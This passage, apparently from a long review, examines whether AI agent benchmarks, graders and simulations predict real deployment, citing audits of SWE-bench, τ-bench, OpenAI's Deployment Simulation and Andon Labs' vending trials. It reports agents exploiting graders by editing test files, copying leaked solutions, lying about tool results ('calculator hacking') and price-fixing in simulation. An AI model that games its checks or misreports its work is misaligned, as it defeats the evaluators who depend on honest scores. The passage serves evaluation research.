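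- *Transition*: the world responds differently. The real refund tool sometimes times out.
- *Reward*: success means something different. The test may ignore fees and delays that the shop cares about.

The list is useful to anyone building a test, but a small total gap can be misleading. If the simulated customers are too easy to deal with and the simulated tools are too unreliable, the two errors may cancel, as they did for the coffee program with coarse steps. The scheme also requires the same agent to go from the simulation into the world, and Zhu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it does.

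Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tried to find out which source matters most. They tested 21 models on 199 tool-use tasks, which they disturbed in 22 ways, each based on a documented fault or published study. Accuracy fell by less than 5% when they disturbed the observations, by about 30% when the tools' responses failed, and by about 40% when information about the tools was misleading, which they classed under reward.

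These figures don't establish a general ranking. The observation tests used typing errors and reworded text, but Liu and colleagues cite a much larger observation gap for language. When requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but then filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones. The tool-failure tests made the first call fail in every trial, far more often than a working shop would tolerate. The models in these tests were small ones and OpenAI's o4-mini, all well behind today's best.

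The disturbances are also simulated and need validating. Zhou and colleagues give an agent full credit if it retries the right tool after a time-out. In a real shop, the first refund may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived, so an agent that retries could refund the customer twice.

Singh and colleagues start from the claim a test is meant to support instead of the gap between the sandbox and reality. They use "sandbox" for five overlapping kinds of test: simulations, digital twins (models linked to data from a real machine or process), security ranges for staged attacks, trials under a regulator's supervision, and environments for software agents. They grade the evidence from a test as strong, moderate, weak or absent on each of fifteen dimensions. These include whether the timing is realistic, whether the network behaves like the real one, whether machinery responds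 as it would in reality, and whether anyone has compared the results with results outside the sandbox. A claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on.

In one example, an agent does well on simulated websites and tools, and somebody concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The records of what the agent did may be complete and repeatable, which earns two strong grades. But nobody has shown that the permission controls would restrain the agent in a real account, so support for the safety claim is graded "absent". The test does support the narrower claim that the agent can complete these tasks with these simulated tools.

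Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, thinks weaknesses multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through poor tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulation and 25% through poor grading, it keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Under a weakest-link rule the limit would be 70%, and better grading would not raise it until the tasks improved. Caban presents the formula as a rough guide, not a theorem, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure validity as a percentage. But multiplication shows that several moderate faults can combine into a serious one, which the weakest-link rule misses. Singh and colleagues accept that strong grades throughout would not prove a claim. Caban also warns that agreement between graders can't make up for an unrealistic simulation, because the graders may all be accurately scoring the wrong thing.

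Zhu and colleagues consider some departures from reality acceptable. BrowseComp, a test of agents that search for information, uses the live web, so the results depend on what the search engine returns that day. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed set of documents. The live version is better for measuring how an agent performs on the real web, while the fixed version is better for comparing two models under equal conditions, which is also why engineers compare wings in a wind tunnel.

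This is a good defence of controlled tests, as long as nobody assumes that the model that does best in the test will also do best in other settings. In the language tests, Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than GPT-5's in English but 18 points higher in Chinese. A shop with mostly Chinese-speaking customers could therefore run a fair comparison in English and choose the wrong model.

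## What happens when the test's own code or grader is wrong?

Errors in the test software can make the refund agent's score wrong. A *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring, can contain mistakes just as the coffee program could. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that the correctness of an agent test depends on how the instructions, the reference solution, the grader and the environment work together, so checking the answer key alone is not enough.

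Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should pass the result if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

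### Graders that pass bad work

One of their examples is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database has not changed. An agent that sends only empty replies doesn't change the database either, so it passes these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

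The later τ²-bench has the same fault. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested its grader on 146 airline and banking tasks, and an agent that did nothing earned full marks on 23 of them. On another 33, the grader failed that agent but passed at least one *near-miss*, a solution with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. It caught only about half of the near-misses on those 33 tasks.

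Many graders are too lenient because they check too little. KernelBench tested programs for graphics chips on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In a data-processing task that Zhang and colleagues examined, the grader compared five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that got the totals right but assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

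### Tests that fail good work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. An agent has to fix each bug, and hidden tests determine whether it passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

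In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a good fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, which the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had asked for. One task described a single bug, but the original programmers had fixed three and the tests covered all three, so an agent that fixed only the bug described would fail.

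The 59.4% is a share of the hard problems OpenAI selected. It equals 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark of 500. But the best models were by then failing only about 19% of the benchmark, so it could measure little further improvement.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and that human engineers judged 249 broken. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks and failing only about 144, so they must have passed some tasks that each review judged broken. This was possible because one of the faults was tests that accept incomplete fixes.

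Sometimes the grader works but the answer key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. The physicists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and once they corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

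*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists traced the causes of 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They blamed the question or answer key for 194, the grader for 95 and the model for only 19. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, although the two are equal. On the physics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The reviewers also removed flawed questions, leaving 116 of the original 202, so the rise doesn't show exactly how much the errors had lowered the score.

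### Broken surroundings and bad timing

An agent can also fail because its environment doesn't work. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, relied on live websites. When the sites changed their layouts and addresses, 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Zhang and colleagues ran the official solutions to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. In their set-up, 22 solutions failed their tasks' tests, 10 produced no verdict and one environment failed to build. The researchers blamed their own installation rather than the benchmark, but anyone who had run only an AI agent in that set-up might have blamed the agent.

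Timing caused a subtler grading fault in *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated house in which agents operate lights, air conditioners and other devices. On requests that only hinted at what the user wanted, GPT-4.1 succeeded 44% of the time, less often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller model changed the brightness of lights at once, whereas GPT-4.1 faded them over two or three seconds. The grader measured the brightness as soon as the agent finished, while GPT-4.1's lights were still changing. When the researchers waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's success rate rose to 62%.

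Seo and colleagues defend the immediate check because the users hadn't asked for a gradual change and a longer wait would give other devices time to alter the room. These reasons are fair, but hardly anyone who asked for more light would call a two-second fade a failure. The definition of success has to include when to check the result, and designers can easily make that choice without noticing.

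### Leaked answers

A correct grader can still give a misleading score if the agent has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that every model it checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

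Agents can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### How grader errors distort a score

Suppose the shop's grader passes 90% of correct refunds and also 20% of incorrect ones. Write *s* for the agent's true success rate, *a* for the share of correct work that passes and *b* for the share of incorrect work that passes. The measured rate is

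*m* = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, three agents would get these results:

| True success rate | Measured rate | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of fails that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 34% | 5% |
| 60% | 62% | 13% | 16% |
| 90% | 83% | 2% | 53% |

The middle agent's score is nearly right because the two kinds of error almost cancel. The weak agent's score is too high and the strong agent's is too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42.

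The last column helps to explain the physics results. The grader is equally bad in every row, but the strong agent makes so few real mistakes that most of its recorded failures are grader errors. As models improve, faults in the test will cause a growing share of their recorded failures, even if the test gets no worse.

If the shop knows *a* and *b*, it can work backwards:

*s* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

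For the strong agent, this gives (0.83 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 90%. Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the sampling error, so a margin of ±3 points becomes about ±4.3.

To estimate *a* and *b*, the shop can run agents whose true success rate it knows. An agent that always does the right thing should score *a*, and one that never does should score *b*. The estimate of *b* is less reliable, because a grader that fails an agent for doing nothing may still pass one that refunds the wrong amount.

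A safer method is to have people re-mark a sample of the agent's own passes and a sample of its fails. The true pass rate is then the measured pass rate times the share of passes that are right, plus the measured fail rate times the share of fails that are wrong. For the strong agent, this is 0.83 × 0.976 + 0.17 × 0.529, or 90% again.

### When the agent finds the fault

An AI agent, unlike a physical object, can search a program for mistakes. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three leading models of early 2026 to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. The models found a way on 409 tasks, or 22%, without seeing the graders' code. Because the models had been told to look, the result doesn't show how often they would do this unprompted.

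Some faults compromise every task in a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that agents taking SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on paid programming jobs, could alter the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, whose graders accepted results from an environment the agent could change.

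An agent that exploits the grader turns the grader's random errors into a bias. Suppose a new version of the refund agent still handles 60% of requests correctly but has found a way to make 80% of its failures look like successes. Its measured rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 86%. If the shop applies its usual correction, with the old value of 0.2 for *b*, it gets 94%. The correction increases the error because it uses an error rate measured on a different agent. Re-marking would expose the problem, since more than a third of the new agent's passes would be found to be wrong.

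The bias can grow if developers use the same grader in training, because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a pass. According to research described in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), a grader that makes random errors can still teach the right behaviour in a simple model of training, as long as it passes correct work more often than incorrect work. Consistent false passes do more harm and can make training stall or collapse. In one experiment, making half of the training graders too lenient cut the model's true ability by 7 points.

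### Checking the test before trusting the score

Most of the remedies resemble those for scientific code. Zhang and colleagues give each grader a set of attempts whose correct verdicts they know in advance, much as a programmer tests a simulation on a manufactured solution. For the refund test, the set might look like this:

| Attempt | Correct verdict | Fault revealed by a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
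| Follow a solution known to be right | Pass | Broken environment or impossible task |
| Do nothing | Fail | Grader that rewards inaction |
| Refund the right order but the wrong amount | Fail | Grader that checks too little |
| Look up the order twice, then refund it correctly | Pass | Grader that insists on one method |

When the agent should refuse a request, the test needs an extra check, such as whether the agent told the customer why it refused. Otherwise an agent that does nothing will pass, as happened in τ-bench.

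Next, the tester plants a fault by deleting one of the grader's checks, then runs the same attempts again. If every verdict stays the same, none of the attempts tested that check, and the set needs another near-miss. Zhang and colleagues also run everything three times and exclude tasks whose verdicts change. The grader gave the correct verdict on every attempt for 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks.

Reading *transcripts*, the records of what an agent did, can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its benchmark's graders, 27 of which the developers had first blamed on the model. Suspicious successes need checking too. While revising CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always seemed to succeed at one kind of attack. A mistake in the set-up had given the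 agents a shortcut, and closing it lowered their success rates by 10%.

When the grader is an AI model, its verdicts need checking against human ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the same input twice for each task, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The judge also rejected 47 correct answers that were worded differently from the answer key.

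Simple percentage agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If a judge and a human expert each pass 90% of the work, they will agree 82% of the time even if they choose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. On a sample of 70 SimuHome tasks, kappa was 0.83 between the AI judge and people, and 0.91 between the people themselves. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a related scale, for scores that decide whether a system goes into use.

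### Faults that these checks can miss

Running the official solution can't reveal a mistake that the solution and the grader share, just as proving that a program meets its specification can't reveal a mistake that is in both. The developers in *From Dead Code* therefore also solved each task using the method prescribed in the instructions and recorded how accurate the result was. They found four cases where that method could not reach the accuracy the grader required. This check still depends on reading the instructions correctly.

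Checking a test with known attempts reveals only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Zhang and colleagues call their checks necessary but not sufficient, because agents can produce solutions unlike any of those attempts. Repeated runs don't help with a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

Audits also tend to look only for mistaken fails. On four of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt had failed. The TheoPhysEval corrections likewise began with answers that seemed wrong, and Seo and colleagues reviewed 155 of their AI judge's fails and found that 5 were mistaken. Such reviews can raise a score but almost never lower it, because nobody checks the passes for wrong answers. For strong models, which give few wrong answers, the corrected scores are probably still more accurate than the original ones, but they have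 some upward bias.

None of these checks shows whether a correct test predicts what an agent will do in real use, and none can reliably detect leaked answers. A model that has memorised the official fix submits working code, so a correct grader will pass it. The transcript may reveal this, as it did for GPT-5.2, but a model can also use what it remembers without mentioning it. New, unpublished tasks are a better safeguard, but only until their answers leak.

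## How well do tests with simulated users and tools predict real use?

Even with a flawless grader and no leaked answers, the refund agent's score measures only how it treats simulated customers. To find out whether the score predicts how the agent will treat real customers, the shop has to compare it with the agent's results in real use. Several teams made such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, for chatbots, customer-service agents, coding agents and an agent that ran a vending machine.

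These comparisons are more convincing when the testers fix their forecast before they see the real results. Otherwise the comparison can slide into calibration.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method called Deployment Simulation. It needs no simulated users, because it reuses conversations that real people had with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

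1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Fix a grader for each kind and count how often it appears. If 25 in 100,000 replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
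5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, outside software that connects to the models, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to ordinary chat. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, each either forbidden content or dishonest conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

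A forecast's error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

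| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error factor of forecast | Error factor if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
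| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools succeeded, because the rate tripled and the simulation showed it. But the forecast for calculator hacking would have badly misled anyone who relied on it.

Across three releases, forecast and real rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But copying the previous model's rates would probably also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

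### Did the forecasts beat simpler methods?

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts on the forbidden-content categories that both covered. The hard prompts were real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of forbidden content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

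The prediction that rates would not change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall average score was no better. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in 8. This comparison favors the simulation, because a no-change prediction is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories they will be. The simulation is most useful as a warning that a rate may be about to change.

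OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers filed a second set after the release. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed the second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, including a typing error that had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

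The original March forecasts beat neither simpler method by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts clearly beat the hard prompts before the corrections but only narrowly afterwards (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues report this and say that the corrected result should not count as confirmation. The April forecasts are still much better evidence than a comparison made after the results were known. But only 4 of the 13 cases behind the 92% figure come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from retrospective studies of earlier releases.

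### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay differs technically from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also took real users' conversations with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with the same model. This removed the first cause, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay.

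The largest errors came mostly from the replay. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the worst error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, which they have since changed. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled, as the errors from coarse time steps and missing evaporation did for the coffee, so removing one could make some forecasts worse.

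The real rate of a typical behaviour also varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to use the most recent conversations available.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched the web. When the researchers later applied their automated search to a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the release. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common behaviour, which the team already knew about when they ran the search.

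For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their search of real conversations found none. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the search catches any kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the 700,000 sampled conversations.

### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disastrous failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Testers can look for such failures by choosing conversations likely to provoke them, but then they need another way to estimate how often those conversations occur.

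The method also simulates only one reply. The conversation before it took place with the old model, so the test doesn't show how the user would respond to the new one. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials. The difference between users' messages to the old and new models caused fairly small errors for GPT-5.4, but that model was a modest update to a familiar product. If the shop's new agent could be talked into issuing vouchers, a replay of old conversations might reveal the first voucher, but not the many customers who would hear about it and ask for their own.

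A forecast can also look accurate when the grader is faulty. Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all lies would make both the predicted and the observed rates too low, and the two could still match. For some kinds of dishonesty, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intentions, which future models may not write down.

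This makes it awkward that OpenAI is assessing itself. It chose the behaviours, wrote the graders, and holds both the conversations and the real results. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts but can't check its count of the lies. The company did publish results that count against its method, which many self-assessments would have left out.

To see what outsiders could do without private data, the team repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, and was right in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough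 idea of which problems are common. It is less clear how well this would work for another company's models, because WildChat contains only conversations with ChatGPT.

Another advantage of the replayed conversations is that models seldom recognize them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

### A model that imitates the tools

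Replaying a conversation is harder when the model also uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model imitate the tools. Its researchers took about 120,000 records of employees using the company's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

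A third model then saw the real and simulated continuations side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 also imitated the tools, so it may have missed its own mistakes when judging the result.

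Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with imitated tools, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the real sessions. This supports using imitated tools to test a model whose real sessions the imitator can look up. The support is weaker for a new model that acts differently from the recorded sessions, because the record then gives the imitator less useful information. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no comparison with its later behaviour.

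### Simulated customers and human ones

A shop with no past conversations to replay has to test its AI agent on simulated customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% depending on that model. A shop could therefore mistake a change of simulator for an improvement in its agent.

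They then replaced the simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. Each level corresponded to the number of times the agent had succeeded in five runs with simulated customers, from none at the hardest level to all five at the easiest. With American participants, the agent succeeded on 31% of attempts at the hardest tasks, compared with 0% in simulation, but on only 39% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

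Averaged over the six levels, the simulated success rate was 50% by design, and the rate with American participants was 45%. The average looks fairly accurate because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled. They would not cancel for a shop with mainly easy or mainly hard requests.

But chance probably exaggerated these errors. An agent that succeeds at a task a fifth of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. Some of the "hardest" tasks may therefore have been easier than they seemed, and some of the "easiest" ones harder. Running the simulation again on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap was due to people rather than chance.

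The differences between groups are harder to explain this way, because everyone's tasks came from the same set. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, but only 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%. The simulated results were also further from the real ones for the group the agent served worse. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would not find out before launch that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

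Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. The people more often misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Developers who study simulated failures may therefore fix the wrong problems.

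A larger study found that most simulated customers were too easy to serve. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of messages from people. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number straight away, while people made the agent ask.

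GPT-4o's messages were among the less lifelike, yet success rates with it came closest to those with people. The gap averaged 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-4o may be less accurate next time, because it was picked as the best of many simulators after the results were known. Even so, a shop that needs only a success rate should choose its simulator by comparing success rates, not by how human it sounds. In a small trial, instructing one model to act more like a person made it more lifelike in some ways but made its success rates less accurate.

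People also disagreed with the benchmark's grader. Among conversations the grader had marked as failures, people rated 71% as successful, and they rated 33% of those it had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people may have been wrong in some cases, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

The people in both studies were paid to play a part from written instructions, so neither study validated simulated customers against real ones, who have their own money at stake and no script. Neither study tested a forecast fixed in advance. The results are good reason to distrust an unchecked simulator, but a shop might find a different gap from the one they measured. Zhou and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise of using simulated customers for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see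 whether the ranking holds.

### Code that passes and code that people would use

Coding benchmarks replace the person who decides whether to accept the work, although they don't simulate a customer. In SWE-bench Verified, hidden tests take the place of a *maintainer*, who reads each proposed change to a real open-source project and either merges it or asks for a better one.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI testing organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by AI. METR also included 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know who had written which changes, and they would have merged only 68% of the human-written ones.

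That figure reflects how much reviewers' opinions vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the hidden tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug.

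The comparison covers small fixes in three projects, and METR made it after the benchmark scores were known. It is also somewhat unfair to the models, because they couldn't revise rejected changes as a human programmer can. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's best, so the 24-point gap may no longer apply. The study does show that code can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, so a test score can't simply be treated as a measure of how often maintainers would accept the code.

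### From a simulated shop to a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business and other AI models play its customers. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic to have a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small fridge of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the purpose was to see how the simulated research carried over to the physical world.

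It lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would stop offering discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

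Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar results elsewhere, from seven machines with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. No agent made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from the company's staff. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer ordered a thousand of these credits.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson attributed the difference mainly to human customers being able to talk to the agent, which "created all of these strange scenarios". That fits the studies of simulated customers. However, these customers were staff at AI companies, who enjoy trying to trick an AI shopkeeper, and Andon Labs admits that this makes the trials less realistic. Customers in an ordinary office might have tried to trick it less often. The first shop was also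 still partly simulated, since its email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's loss-making weeks became rare after the agent got newer models, a record of what it had paid for each item, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. But the agent was still easy to fool. It nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids, until a member of staff stepped in. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* quickly manipulated the agent when it ran a machine in their newsroom. Because the changes to the agent were made together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement a better simulation score would have predicted.

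These trials compared a general impression of success in simulation with one of failure in the office, and nobody had forecast the shop's profits in advance. They were much more useful for showing what the simulation had left out, and Andon Labs used those lessons to build a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the new version covers a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the real trials led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year.

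The simulation still produces results that nobody has checked against a real business. Futurism reports that when several agents ran competing machines in one simulated location, Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. This shows that Claude can fix prices with other AI shopkeepers. It would take a test in a real market to find out how often it would do so with human competitors, who might refuse or report it.

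## How well do simulated physical worlds predict what AI systems do in real ones?

The same command can be sent to a lamp many times, whereas a customer is unlikely to argue about the same refund twice, so smart lights allow a simulated home to be compared with a real one trial by trial. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using SimuHome, a simulator whose grader sometimes checked the lights GPT-4.1 was controlling before they had finished fading. The team sent the same commands to SimuHome and to smart lights in a real home, where a camera recorded what the lights did. In each session, the team first checked that the camera could distinguish on from off, and they discarded sessions in which daylight blurred the difference.

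They define two measures. *Verdict fidelity* is how often the simulated and real verdicts agree, and *false clearance risk* is how often a simulated pass fails in reality:

verdict fidelity = P(simulated verdict = real verdict)

false clearance risk = P(real fail | simulated pass)

A simulator can have high verdict fidelity and still have a high false clearance risk. Suppose it predicts failure in 90 of 100 trials and success in the other ten. In reality, all 90 fail, and so do five of the ten. Verdict fidelity is 95% because the simulator was right about 95 of the 100 trials, but the false clearance risk is 50% because half of the trials it passed failed in reality. Neither measure counts trials where evidence is missing, for example because of a bad camera view, so the team reports those separately.

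### When to look at the lamp

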